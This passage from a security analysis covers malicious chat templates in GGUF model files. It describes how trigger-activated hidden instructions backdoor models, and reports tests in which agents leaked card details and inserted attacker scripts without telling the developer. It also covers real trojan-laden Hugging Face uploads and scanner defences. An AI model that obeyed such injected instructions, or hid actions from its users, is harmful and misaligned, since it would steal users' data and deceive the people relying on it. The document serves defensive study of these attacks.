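Google's open-weight Gemma 4 has a template of about 250 lines. NobodyWho points out that any chat application for the model therefore needs an interpreter that can run a program of that size whenever someone adds a message. NobodyWho uses minijinja for this and llama.cpp's server uses its own engine, neither of which needs Python.

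In *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template*, a user on Hugging Face's forum describes noticing odd behaviour after downloading a Gemma 4 GGUF file from Hugging Face through Ollama. The file's metadata still contained the full template, but Hugging Face had also sent Ollama a separate, simpler Go template of 159 bytes, and Ollama used that one.

The short template has places for a system prompt, a user prompt and a response, but none for tool definitions, tool results or reasoning settings. A simple question would probably still get a normal answer, so a quick test could easily miss these omissions.

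A poor translation caused this loss, not a limit of Go's template engine, which has loops and conditions and can read the list of tools. Ollama uses formatting code written for Gemma 4 with the copy in its own library, and the user did not see the problem there.

vLLM can run the full template but recommends a replacement made to work with its own code for reading tool calls. In *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a user reports that the replacement dropped the model's reasoning during tool calls in version 0.20.0, and that removing it fixed the problem. A single user's report is thin evidence of a general bug, but it shows that even a template from the server's own developers needs testing.

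### Restricting which templates run

An operator can also keep the engine and control which templates reach it.

The simplest defence is to ignore the template in the model file and supply a reviewed copy. Both vLLM and llama.cpp have a start-up option for this. The override must apply to every endpoint that renders a template, including less obvious ones such as reranking. If the reviewed copy is clean, the override also keeps hidden instructions in the file's template from reaching the model.

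The best source for that copy is usually the model's original developer, although many operators use community versions that fix bugs. For example, *Fixed jinja chat templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 & 3.8 (v22.3)*, by scchow, offers a replacement for Alibaba's Qwen templates. When a tool call fails, this template adds a warning to the prompt, and after a second failure it adds an instruction to try a different approach. The documentation discloses these additions, and their purpose is helpful, but an operator should still review the template as carefully as the one it replaces, because it is a stranger's program that adds instructions to the prompt.

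A server could instead accept only templates on a list of approved hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and changing even one space produces a different hash. A company needs to approve only the templates for the models it runs. Reviewing all 3,130 distinct templates that Fogel and colleagues counted on Hugging Face would be too much for one company, but a large platform could do it.

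Hash lists need regular updates because developers keep changing their templates. The security company Palo Alto Networks reproduces a change history for Gemma 4 that includes at least three fixes to the official template, covering tool calls, images in tool results, and reasoning. An operator with an outdated list would either block the corrected template or keep running the faulty one. Many organisations also edit templates for good reasons, such as adding their own system prompt, and would have to approve each edited version.

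The server should compare the whole template rather than search it for a familiar phrase. SGLang's reranking code looked for a sentence from the Qwen3 prompt and then ran any template that contained it. llama.cpp's old method was much safer because once it recognised a template, it formatted the conversation with its own C++ code instead of running the template.

vLLM refuses templates in requests by default. This has no effect on templates that arrive with the model, so an operator who downloads files from strangers also needs one of the other restrictions.

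The most restrictive option is to replace the template with fixed formatting code from the model's developer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses "a render program, not a Jinja template", according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). The program must format messages, images, tool definitions and tool results with the exact control tokens the model learned in training.

The safety of formatting code depends on where it comes from. If the server imports a Python file from the model's repository, that file can do more damage than a sandboxed template, and the operator must again rely on `trust_remote_code`. If the code is part of the server, as with Ollama's formatter for Gemma 4, the person who uploads a GGUF file can't change it. But the server's maintainers then have to add and review code for each new format, work that chat templates were meant to avoid.

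### Compatibility and formatting errors

Templates are usually written for Python's Jinja2, and other engines do not always behave the same way. Hugging Face advises authors to replace Python's string methods with Jinja filters, and warns that printing a list or dictionary directly can produce different quotation marks in another engine. ochafik tests minja by rendering many models' templates in both minja and Jinja2 and checking that the output matches exactly.

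When an engine can't handle a template, an error is better than a silent failure because the operator notices it. scchow reports that minja's text replacement can silently delete a whole message if the message starts with the text to be replaced. The model would then answer without seeing what the user wrote.

Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, found that even a stray "none" in the prompt disrupted Kimi K2.5's output. Its article *The Benchmark Gap* advises operators to compare the output of a model's template with that of the developer's own service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which describes an investigation of Kimi K2's tool calls, recommends using only copies of the model with corrected templates.

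Security features can also introduce formatting differences. llama.cpp's engine can label the parts of a prompt that came from the user, so the server can treat any control markers they type as ordinary text. But some templates add a space before each message so that the tokenizer can join the space to the first word. With labelling on, the space counts as part of the template and becomes a separate token, so the token sequence differs slightly from the model's expected format. Templates that build a marker from a message's role also stop working properly, because the role counts as user input.

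Small engines also gain features to support new models. In 2026, a model called Reka Edge needed three features that llama.cpp's engine lacked, including repeating a string a given number of times. llama.cpp's *jinja : support ensure_ascii=true, string repetition and int/float self-filtering (#21623)* added them and also corrected how the new code handled invalid characters. None of these features gives a template access to the operating system, but each adds code that may contain bugs.

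### Memory bugs in C++ engines

A template engine written in C++ prevents attacks that go through Python, but it can have memory bugs like those in llama.cpp's GGUF parser. ochafik warns that an untrusted template could try to exploit bugs in minja to steal users' conversations, and says the project has only limited fuzzing (automated testing with malformed input).

*CVE-2026-18581* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a malformed template that makes llama.cpp's template parser fail an internal check, which normally stops the program. INCIBE rates the flaw as low severity (3.3 under CVSS version 3) and does not mention code execution.

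A template can also trigger bugs in code that runs after it. llama.cpp's advisory on the tokenizer flaw mentioned earlier, *GHSA-7rxv-5jhh-j6xx*, lists templates among the inputs that could cause the memory error. Even a bug-free template engine would not have prevented that attack, because the dangerous input was the text the engine produced.

Other memory flaws in llama.cpp have little to do with templates. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43632* (2026) describes a flaw that affects six server endpoints, including one that renders a template without generating an answer. The server can free the model's vocabulary from memory while a request is still using it, but only if the operator has set the server to unload idle models. Tokarev and Itach reported this flaw and nine others, none of them in the template engine.

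On this evidence, moving from unsandboxed Jinja2 to a C++ engine is a large improvement. The Python attack works reliably with ordinary template code, while the one known flaw in llama.cpp's template parser appears to cause only a crash. The difference between a C++ engine and an up-to-date Jinja2 sandbox is smaller. minijinja has an advantage over both because it doesn't run on Python and is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors. All of these engines still need limits on time and memory, since a template can loop for too long in any of them.

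### Restricting features or controlling authors

Fogel and colleagues argue against restricting what templates can do, because restrictions would break legitimate functions. They would instead control who writes templates and require provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of who produced a file and what it was made from.

Fogel and colleagues' objection is weak when applied to code execution. Chat templates do not need access to Python's internals, and engines without it already run the long templates of current models. The compatibility problems described above come from differences in syntax and behaviour, which developers can fix without restoring that access. Provenance checks would also be a poor substitute for restricting the engine, because a publisher can sign a malicious file, and the signature does not stop its template from running commands. Fogel and colleagues accept that sandboxing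 can deal with flaws like the one in llama-cpp-python, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears.

A template engine with fewer features would largely fail to stop hidden instructions, because the malicious templates tested use the same loops, conditions and text comparisons as legitimate ones. In tests of three models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, the attack's success rate differed from the llama.cpp result by less than 5% on average. The real attacks that Düzgün found also used ordinary template features and did not need to escape from the engine.

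A stricter engine could prevent templates from inspecting message text, which would stop an attacker from triggering an instruction only after a certain phrase. It would also break templates that look inside messages to remove old reasoning, and the attacker could still add the same instruction to every conversation. Reviewed overrides, hash lists and fixed formatting code work better against this attack because they let the operator decide whose template the server uses. Fogel and colleagues recommend this kind of control.

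## Templates that give the model hidden instructions

A malicious chat template can steer the model by adding hidden instructions to the prompt, without running code on the server. This requires only permitted template logic, so a server is still exposed even if it has every fix described so far and a perfect sandbox.

Fogel and colleagues express the attack as a formula. Let *m* be the list of messages and *T*(*m*) the prompt that the original template makes from them. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase *τ* and a hidden instruction *π*. The altered template *T′* then works as follows:

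*T′*(*m*) = *π* followed by *T*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains *τ*

*T′*(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise

Trying out the model is a poor test, as the second line shows. Without the trigger phrase, the altered template produces exactly the same prompt as the original, so the model's behavior doesn't change. The attacker can choose a phrase that the intended victims are likely to type anyway, so there is no need to contact them. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

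In the first case, the hidden text comes before the operator's system prompt and looks like a system message, which developers train models to treat as authoritative. The user doesn't see it, because a chat window displays the messages and not the rendered prompt. A filter that checks incoming requests for suspicious instructions also misses it, because the template adds the text after the filter has run. An operator who logged the rendered prompts could find it, but only after somebody had used the trigger.

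Many honest templates add text to the prompt, such as a default system message or today's date. A malicious template does the same, but the added text serves the attacker and the operator does not know about it. Fogel and colleagues also built a protective template, which removes fake role markers from users' messages and labels the rest as untrusted. Combined with a safety-oriented system prompt, it raised seven models' average refusal rate for jailbreak attempts (requests written to get around a model's safety training) from about 61% to 73%.

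### When hidden text ends in running code

The line between steering a model and running code is less clear when the model controls an agent, a program that carries out actions the model requests. Suppose a developer uses a coding agent with shell access, which means that it can run operating system commands. The attack could then go as follows:

1. The agent sends the conversation to the inference server.
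2. The server renders the template, which adds an instruction to download a script and run it.
3. The model follows the instruction and replies with a request to run a command, in the notation it uses for any other tool call.
4. The agent receives the request and runs the command.

The attacker's code is now running on the agent's machine with the agent's permissions, although the template engine only output text. If the agent and the server share a machine, the damage could be as bad as in the SGLang attack.

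The attack can still fail at the third or fourth step. The model may ignore the instruction, the agent may have no suitable tool, or its settings may require a person to approve each command.

| | Code-executing template | Instruction-injecting template |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker exploits | A renderer without an effective sandbox | A model that follows instructions |
| Where the attacker's code runs | On the inference server | Wherever an agent or a person runs it, if anyone does |
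| How reliably it works | Almost always on vulnerable software | Depends on the model, the agent and the user |
| Effect of a template sandbox | Blocks it, unless the template escapes | None |

### Pillar Security's demonstration

The security company Pillar Security demonstrated the attack in July 2025. In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (2025), Fogel describes altering the template of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, without changing its weights. The model told jokes and answered general questions normally, but when a user asked for a web page, the template added an instruction that made the model put a malicious script in the page's code.

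Phi-4-mini was a good choice for an attacker because it needs a custom template to call functions, so an unfamiliar template would not look strange. Hugging Face's site also made the change easy to miss because it displayed only the template of the first GGUF file in a repository, and a repository often holds several quantised versions of one model. A user could read a clean template on the site and then download a different file whose template had been altered.

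This attack and Peng's attack on llama-cpp-python both happen when the template is rendered, but Peng's targets the template engine, while this one targets the model. Pillar contrasts the two attacks but incorrectly describes Peng's as running code while the model loads.

Pillar reported the problem to Hugging Face on 6 June 2025. A week later, Hugging Face replied that this was a matter of how its site displays templates, not a vulnerability, and that it would make no immediate changes. LM Studio, a popular desktop program for running models, answered that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download and choosing ones they trust. This argument again relies on the operator's consent, and it is weaker here because LM Studio's search page did not show templates, so a user who wanted to review one had to look elsewhere.

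### Tests on eighteen models

To see whether models beyond the one in the demonstration would follow the hidden text, researchers from Pillar and Fujitsu tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the original template and with the altered one, both with and without the trigger phrase in the question, so that they could separate the effect of the template from any effect of the phrase alone.

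In the first test, each model answered 500 factual questions per condition. The trigger was an ordinary phrase used to request precision, and the hidden instruction was to give wrong but plausible answers. With the original template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly on average. Using only the trigger or only the altered template changed accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points on average. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%.

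The wrong answers were hard to spot. A model with the original template correctly answered "the priesthood" when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him. With the altered template and the trigger, it answered just as fluently that his father wanted him to be a doctor.

The second test measured how often the hidden instruction made a model include a link the attacker had chosen. The link was either visible, placed in a comment that a web browser would not display, or encoded so that a reader would not recognise it.

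| Result with the altered template and trigger | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.148 | 0.002 (Llama-3.1-70B) | 0.676 (Qwen3-4B) |
| Visible link | 0.90 | 0.39 (Llama-3.2-1B) | 1.00 (several) |
| Hidden link | 0.81 | 0.50 (Gemma-2-9B) | 1.00 (several) |
| Encoded link | 0.67 | 0.00 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 1.00 (three models) |

No model produced the link in any of the other three conditions.

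The averages for the hidden and encoded links are probably less precise than they look. Fogel and colleagues report asking each model 100 questions for the encoded link, yet all 18 rates are multiples of 0.2. Independent answers to 100 questions would almost certainly have given some rates like 0.63 or 0.78. The rates for the hidden link, from 200 questions per model, are all multiples of 0.05. The tests may have had far fewer distinct outcomes than the number used to calculate the confidence intervals. The results for the visible link and the factual questions don't show this pattern, and those effects are so large that the main conclusion still holds.

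Larger models were often easier to steer. Among the Llama models, accuracy with the trigger fell from 19.2% at 1 billion parameters to 0.2% at 70 billion, and the Qwen2.5 models followed the same pattern. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully also do so when the instructions are hidden. This explanation is reasonable, but they say they have shown only a correlation. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Qwen3-4B, which kept more than two-thirds of its answers correct, while the smaller Qwen2.5-3B fell to 17.2%.

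All 18 models are now from older generations. If better instruction-following makes models easier to steer, as suggested, newer models could be easier to steer than these, unless their developers have trained them to question system messages. That training would make them worse at their ordinary work.

### Hijacking agents

In the first of two case studies with real agent software, a browsing agent used test card details to buy two items from a mock shop. The template added its hidden instruction when the labels of a payment form appeared in the conversation, so the user did not have to type a trigger phrase. The instruction led the agent to run a line of code in the browser that sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server. The agent then completed the purchase as usual. It sent the details in all four trials with a checkout and in none of the three where it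 only researched products.

The second case study used OpenHands, a platform for agents that write software. The trigger was a common way of asking for code fit for release. In all five trials, the agent made the requested improvements and also inserted a script from the attacker's address into the web page. The agent didn't mention the script when it explained its changes to the developer. The script ran in the browsers of people who opened the finished application, so the victims had never used the model. The data it collected included a token that gave access to the developer's programming environment.

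Success in all of four or five trials shows that the attack is possible, but so few trials give little information about how often it works. Even four successes in four trials are statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 40%.

Two benchmarks give better estimates. AgentDojo pairs ordinary tasks in banking, office work, messaging and travel with possible attacker goals, and automatically checks whether the agent completed the task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. In Agent Security Bench, each agent has legitimate tools and one malicious tool, and the hidden instruction is meant to make the agent prefer the malicious one. The table gives the share of episodes in which the attack succeeded.

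| Model | AgentDojo, no trigger | AgentDojo, trigger | Agent Security Bench, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-8B | At most 0.008 | 0.609 | 0.035 | 0.830 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | At most 0.008 | 0.689 | 0.150 | 0.335 |
| Qwen3-8B | At most 0.008 | 0.192 | 0.070 | 0.158 |

The results vary more than those for factual questions. On Agent Security Bench, only Mistral-8B chose the malicious tool most of the time. GPT-OSS-20B chose it in 17.2% of episodes even with the original template, and the attack roughly doubled that rate.

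Qwen3-8B's low AgentDojo rate is hard to compare with the other two models' rates because its hidden instruction was different. It had to work out the details of the tool call, which the other two models received ready-made. In about 46% of its failures, it reasoned only about the user's task and not the hidden text. In another 28%, it ran out of tokens while still reasoning, and in 15% it got the attacker's account number wrong. Fogel and colleagues conclude that the low rate is not a safety property. They are right that nobody should rely on it, since the model rarely refused outright. They also claim that ready-made details would close most of the gap, but they did not test this.

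Users might notice some of these attacks, because an agent that often fails at its job is likely to attract attention. On AgentDojo, Mistral-8B completed 35% of the users' tasks in the baseline condition and 15.7% during the attack. The browsing agent, however, finished its purchase every time.

The benchmarks' own defences did little to stop the attack. AgentDojo's defence marks the e-mails, web pages and other data that an agent fetches, so that the model can tell them apart from instructions. It had no measurable effect because the hidden text arrives with the system message, not in the fetched data. On Agent Security Bench, two of three defences lowered the attack success rate on Mistral-8B only slightly, from 0.830 to 0.787 and 0.820. The third, which changes the agent's instructions, lowered it to 0.362 but left the agent unable to complete any legitimate task.

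Fogel and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only a few of the instructions an attacker might use, and that their experiments with protective templates covered one model per family on a single set of attacks. In February 2026, Fogel added in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* that nobody knew how common altered templates were outside the laboratory.

### Searches before November 2026

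Two searches of Hugging Face had already looked for malicious templates. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson used software from the data analysis company Splunk to examine about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026. Removing duplicates left roughly 50 templates worth reading. Hodgkinson found that they differed in style and structure but not in any way that suggested an attack, and called the threat "plausible but currently unexploited".

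*Canary*, an audit published later in 2026, came to a different result. It examined about 185,000 GGUF models and found 24 dangerous templates. Twenty were written to run code through the template engine, and some contained commands that would have given an outsider control of the machine. The other four ran no code but changed the model's output under certain conditions. One inserted a link into the conversation, along with an instruction not to mention it.

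The audit reports no false positives, meaning that each template did contain a dangerous construct, but this doesn't establish who made the templates or why. The one with the hidden link is in a repository whose name marks it as a test, and some of the others may well be researchers' demonstrations. Hodgkinson may have missed such templates while reducing the data, or people may have uploaded them after January.

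### The first known attacks

On 26 November 2026, the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün, who published the results the next day, found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), the scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories and analysed 572,184 chat templates without rendering them. A manual review then excluded repositories for security testing and research.

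All five models used templates that inject instructions. Düzgün presents them as new because they were real attacks, not laboratory tests. They may not be the first ever uploaded, given *Canary*'s four earlier templates, but they are the first for which a published analysis shows a clear criminal purpose.

The larger campaign came from an account called Mir2k, created on 22 November. It published two models advertised as "uncensored", each with a Windows program hidden at the end of the GGUF file.

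GGUF loaders ignore any bytes after the last tensor, so the model still works as usual with the program stored there. The Safetensors loader prevents this by rejecting any file that the declared tensors do not fill exactly. One of Mir2k's files held the program unaltered, followed by filler, and the other held a compressed copy.

The hidden program could not run until it was extracted from the model file, and the template was designed to get the user to do that. It added a system message telling the model to begin every answer with one line of PowerShell, the command language of Windows. If a user copied and ran that line, it extracted the program from the model file on the user's disk and started it. Loading the model or chatting with it did not start the program.

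The program is a remote access trojan, which gives an outsider control over the computer. According to Düzgün's analysis, as summarised in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), the trojan could steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and spy through the webcam. It also targeted two cryptocurrency wallets and mined the currency Monero when the computer was idle.

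Mir2k uploaded the two files on 22 and 24 November with the trojan already inside but with clean templates. On 26 November, the account replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026). The first version of the command looked for the model file in one fixed folder, while the second searched the user's whole profile, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

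People who downloaded the models before 26 November therefore have the trojan but not the instruction that would activate it. A review of the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong, which is a reason to pin a model to a particular version and check each new version. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected soon, possibly for further attacks.

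The template had no trigger, so the command appeared at the top of every answer. This made the attack much easier to notice than the dormant ones that Fogel and colleagues tested. Mir2k may have been relying on having many users, since a few careless ones among a thousand would have been enough.

The second account, **timdedid**, published three identical copies of a small, 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model aimed at people interested in computer security. Its template did have a trigger, but one so common at the start of questions that many normal conversations would contain it. When triggered, the template added a fake system directive for agents with a PowerShell tool to download a script from the internet and run it in a hidden window.

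This is the agent attack described earlier, carried out against real users. It works only if the agent can run commands without approval and the model follows the directive. A model this small might often fail to follow it, since the smallest model tested, with 1 billion parameters, included the visible link only 39% of the time. Düzgün could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it would have installed.

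### Downloads and takedown

The five models had 2,428 downloads on 27 November.

| Account | Models | Downloads by 27 November | Who had to act on the hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | A person who ran the printed command |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | An agent with permission to run commands |

Düzgün calls these downloads "2400+ Victims" in the post's title, but explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infected computers is unknown and probably much smaller. One person may have downloaded a file several times. Many others will have received a Mir2k file with a clean template, ignored the strange command, or used a computer without Windows.

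The download count rose from 1,502 at the time of the scan to 2,428 a day later, mostly because of Mir2k's models. Faisal reports a count of 2,807 on 28 November. Some of the later downloads may have come from researchers who had read about the models.

All five were still online when Düzgün published. By 28 November, Hugging Face had disabled them for breaking its content policy, according to Faisal, and Cornelißen confirmed their status through Hugging Face's API the next day. But a copy of the timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library on 29 November, with 173 downloads. Cornelißen found that its hash matched the one in Düzgün's analysis. Disabling a repository also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded or that companies keep in internal collections.

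### Which kind of template is the greater risk

None of the five models attacked the template engine. Hugging Face may still have hosted templates that did, because the manual review excluded test and research repositories, and *Canary* had found 20 such templates earlier in the year. File counts are also a poor measure of risk. *Canary* found five times as many templates that attacked the engine as templates with hidden instructions, but it isn't known whether any of those 20 harmed anyone.

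The two accounts had a clear reason to use hidden instructions, which work on llama.cpp, LM Studio and current versions of the main Python servers. Templates that attack the engine fail on all of these. Hidden instructions are less certain to succeed, because the model has to follow them and a person or agent has to act on its output, but they can reach far more potential victims.

The Mir2k attack was aimed at people who run models at home. Its command searched for the model file on the user's own computer, so it would have failed for someone using the model through a company's server. The timdedid attack would work through a server, because its script came from the internet and would run wherever the agent was. An attacker targeting companies could combine that method with a rarer trigger, as in the tests with OpenHands.

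For an operator with an unpatched SGLang or llama-cpp-python, a template that runs code is still more dangerous than one that hides instructions, since a single request can give an attacker control of the server. An up-to-date sandbox in the renderer makes that danger small, and hidden instructions then become the main risk from templates. How serious that risk is depends mostly on what the model's users and agents can do. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead people or show them a harmful link. If the same model controls an agent with a shell, the template's author may be able to run commands on the agent's machine.

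## Scanning model files for malicious templates

A chat template is plain text near the start of a model file, so anyone can check it before a server loads the model. Static scanning, which examines a program without running it, works well against templates that run code. It works much less well against hidden instructions because they use the same features as ordinary templates.

### Reading a template without running it

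A static scanner first extracts the `tokenizer.chat_template` entry from the GGUF metadata, or the matching field or file from a model folder. The crudest check is then to search the template for suspicious strings. JFrog's *GGUF-SSTI*, an entry in the security company's threat catalogue, recommends this and lists examples including Python's internal class attribute and the words `os`, `subprocess`, `eval` and `exec`.

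A scanner that followed this advice literally would flag many harmless templates, because "os" occurs in `bos_token`, the usual name for the marker that starts a text, and "eval" occurs in "retrieval".

A parser avoids these mistakes. It breaks the template into a tree of loops, conditions, variables, attribute lookups and fixed text. In this tree, `bos_token` is a single variable with no connection to Python's `os` module. The scanner can then check every lookup for Python's internal attributes. *c4nary*, the open-source scanner behind the *Canary* audit described earlier, works this way. It uses Jinja2 only to parse the template and never renders it.

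Hugging Face tried a string search soon after the llama-cpp-python flaw became public. Its *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) covered more than 116,000 GGUF models, about 46,000 of which had a template. The search flagged roughly 70 models, but closer inspection found only one dangerous file on the site, which was Peng's own demonstration.

A true hit means the template tries to reach Python's internals, but whether the attempt succeeds depends on the server that renders the template. JFrog's outdated entry still lists llama-cpp-python as the only known case, so someone running an unpatched SGLang server could wrongly dismiss an alert.

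### Checks that render the template

Palo Alto Networks has a similar rule, PAIT-GGUF-101, for GGUF files whose templates contain potentially malicious code. The company's *Understanding Model Threats* also includes a short program developers can use to check a file. The program extracts the template, renders it in Jinja2's sandbox and reports whether the sandbox raised a security error.

The page overstates this test by presenting it as a way to ensure that a template is safe for any later use. The program supplies no messages and treats every other kind of error as a pass, so a template that fails for an ordinary reason gets the same result as a clean one. Code that runs only under certain conditions may not run during the test, and templates with hidden instructions will also pass.

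Rendering also puts the machine doing the check at risk. A template could escape from an outdated version of Jinja2 or keep the scanner busy with enormous loops. The July intrusion at Hugging Face was a related case. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders used a malicious dataset with two ways to run code, one of which was template injection through its configuration, and then collected credentials and entered several internal clusters.

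Parsing a template is much safer than rendering it, but a scanner that reads untrusted files should still run in isolation because GGUF readers have memory flaws.

For a model that fails its scan, Palo Alto Networks recommends rendering the template in a sandbox or, if that isn't possible, alerting the model's creator. Alerting the creator makes sense if they copied a bad template without noticing, but if they are the attacker, it only warns them that somebody has found the template.

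### Code is easier to spot than instructions

No legitimate chat template needs Python's internal attributes, so a scanner can treat any attempt to read them as a serious warning. *c4nary*'s results suggest that this causes very few false alarms. *c4nary*'s developers applied their strictest template rules to 192,032 Hugging Face repositories, a larger run than the *Canary* audit, and 137,698 of these had a template to analyse. The rules flagged 28 repositories, 24 for code execution and four for hidden instructions.

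The developers reviewed all 28 and found no false alarms, although they believe the templates were probably tests or research, not attacks. The result is good, but it probably overstates the scanner's accuracy a little, because they had already corrected its rules whenever a real model on Hugging Face set one off by mistake, and new templates could cause new mistakes. The developers also scanned only one representative file from each repository, so they could have missed an altered template in a second file.

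Hidden instructions have no equally clear sign. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for a combination of three features: a loop over the messages, a condition that checks the user's words for a specific phrase, and system text that the template adds when the condition is true. Each is common in legitimate templates. The combination becomes suspicious when the added text includes a claim of special authority, a web address or an instruction to keep something secret.

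Fogel and colleagues say that a scanner with these rules would have flagged both poisoned files in their evaluation. This is weak evidence, because they wrote both the files and the rules. The first known real attacks are a better test. The timdedid template has the pattern they suggest scanning for, but the Mir2k template had no trigger, so a rule that requires a condition would have missed it. A broader rule that flags any instruction-like text might still have caught it.

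Broader rules flag more harmless templates, because these often include a default system message or instructions for calling tools. *c4nary* once gave softer warnings for 35% of models. Its developers have reduced this to 0.29% and describe these warnings as prompts for a person to review the template, not as findings that it is malicious.

A scanner can be better than a human reader at finding invisible characters. *The Program You Never Read* (Elliott, 2026) describes text that a model can read but a reviewer cannot see on screen. *c4nary* has a strict rule for such characters.

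Attackers can disguise either kind of template from pattern matching, so a clean result does not prove that a file is safe.

### Hugging Face's scanners and the upload test

Hugging Face runs several scanners, most of them from other companies. Cisco contributes its ClamAV antivirus engine, which can also detect unsafe code in common model formats such as PyTorch's. Picklescan, which Hugging Face built with Microsoft, looks for dangerous pickle files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* pages describe two more, Protect AI's Guardian and JFrog's scanner. Guardian checks pickle files, models from the Keras library and other formats. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds, because code inside a model file is not always malicious. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, announced a collaboration with Hugging Face in October 2025.

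These scanners mainly check for known malware and for files that run code when a program reads them. To test whether the scanners would also detect hidden instructions in a template, Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned GGUF models to Hugging Face. The models passed every automated scan. A screenshot in the paper shows the page for one of them, an altered Phi-4 model, with a completed scan and no warnings. The researchers then removed the models.

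The result is unsurprising, since the templates contained only ordinary Jinja2 and none of the scanners was built to check the instructions a template passes to a model. Fogel and colleagues also write that every stage of the scanning treats the template as trusted configuration. That claim may be too strong for templates that run code, because the upload test did not include any and JFrog says it extracts and analyses the metadata of each GGUF model.

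The result was similar in the real attacks of November 2026. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the malicious files while they were online, not even on the two that contained the trojan.

Hugging Face's labeling can be wrong even for threats that the scanners cover. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some models marked "Dangerous" are not malicious and that some malicious models are not marked.

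### Responses since the disclosure

Hugging Face and LM Studio both declined to act on Pillar's report in June 2025, although Hugging Face said it would consider the issue in future versions of its site. Neither had committed to a fix when Fogel and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper.

Hugging Face's later changes have mostly addressed other threats. Its collaboration with VirusTotal added more malware checks, but VirusTotal's announcement focuses on files that run code when a program reads them. In October 2026, Elliott was still warning that a repository's web page can show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one.

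In July 2026, Hugging Face promised on its *Malware Scanning* page to scan every file in every repository at each change. By 29 November, according to Cornelißen, the documentation limited the scan to files under 2 GB. It is unclear whether Hugging Face changed the scanning or only corrected the description. The limit excludes many GGUF files, since a model with 9 billion parameters is about 4.5 GB at four bits per weight.

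Hugging Face's scan in 2024 downloaded only the start of each file, so file size need not prevent a template check. The company is therefore technically able to check every GGUF template on its site, at least for code execution. It disabled the five malicious repositories in November but does not appear to have announced regular template scanning since.

### gguf-radar

Düzgün released a free scanner, gguf-radar, along with the findings about the November attacks. It checks a GGUF file for malicious templates and for data hidden elsewhere in it, without running anything. It can also write a clean copy of the file with the same weights.

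A scanner can use a simple check to find data hidden at the end of a file. The tensor table gives the position and size of every tensor, so the scanner can calculate where the last one ends and compare that with the file's length. Any extra data is suspicious, whatever it contains. This check would catch both of Mir2k's files, including the one whose trojan was compressed and so had no signature an antivirus program could recognise.

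Düzgün identifies four places where an attacker can hide data or instructions in a GGUF file. The November attacks used two of them, the chat template and the end of the file. Düzgün reproduced the other two only in the laboratory. gguf-radar is meant to clean all four.

Nobody has yet published an independent test of how often the tool misses a malicious template or flags a harmless one. Cornelißen points out that the tool's code had been public only since 27 November and recommends reading it before running it in isolation. This is sensible advice for any new security tool, since the tool is itself untrusted code.

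### Comparing the template with the original

An operator can check whether a template matches the one from the model's original developer, without having to judge whether the template is malicious. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files and compares their hashes. If the hashes differ, it shows the changed lines and a similarity score. A company can run the tool automatically and block any model whose template does not match.

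Comparing a template with the original catches every change, whether the new lines run code, add an instruction or remove the operator's system prompt. Disguising the new lines does not help the attacker, because they still differ from the original. A person then has to read only the differences, perhaps ten lines in a template of several hundred.

The reference copy has to come from the developer's own repository. Hodgkinson instead compared the template shown in each GGUF repository's metadata with the one inside the model file. That check can reveal an uploader who displays a different template from the one in the file, but an attacker who controls the repository can make the two match.

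The main weakness is that harmless edits also raise alarms. These include the custom system prompts and bug fixes that make lists of approved hashes hard to maintain, and format changes that people make for particular software when they convert models. Hodgkinson found that mismatches generally had harmless explanations of this kind. A harmless GGUF file may also contain an older version of the official template, but comparing it with the developer's earlier versions too would remove that false alarm.

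*ggufdoctor* renders the template on a fixed set of conversations and reports any prompt that differs from the one produced by the source model's template. It doesn't report changes to comments or layout that leave the prompts the same. It can reveal a hidden instruction with a trigger only if one of the test conversations contains that trigger, so it is better suited to finding formatting errors than deliberate attacks.

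Sometimes no trusted original exists. The developer may have released a base model without a chat template, deleted the repository or never published under a verifiable account. A model made by merging several others may have no obvious parent. For a modified version of a well-known model, such as the "uncensored" ones in the November attacks, the operator can usually compare the template with the underlying model's. If that is impossible, somebody has to review the whole template as unfamiliar code or write a replacement from the model's documentation. Comparison also can't detect an attack by the original developer, because the malicious template will match the original.

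### Most alarms will be false

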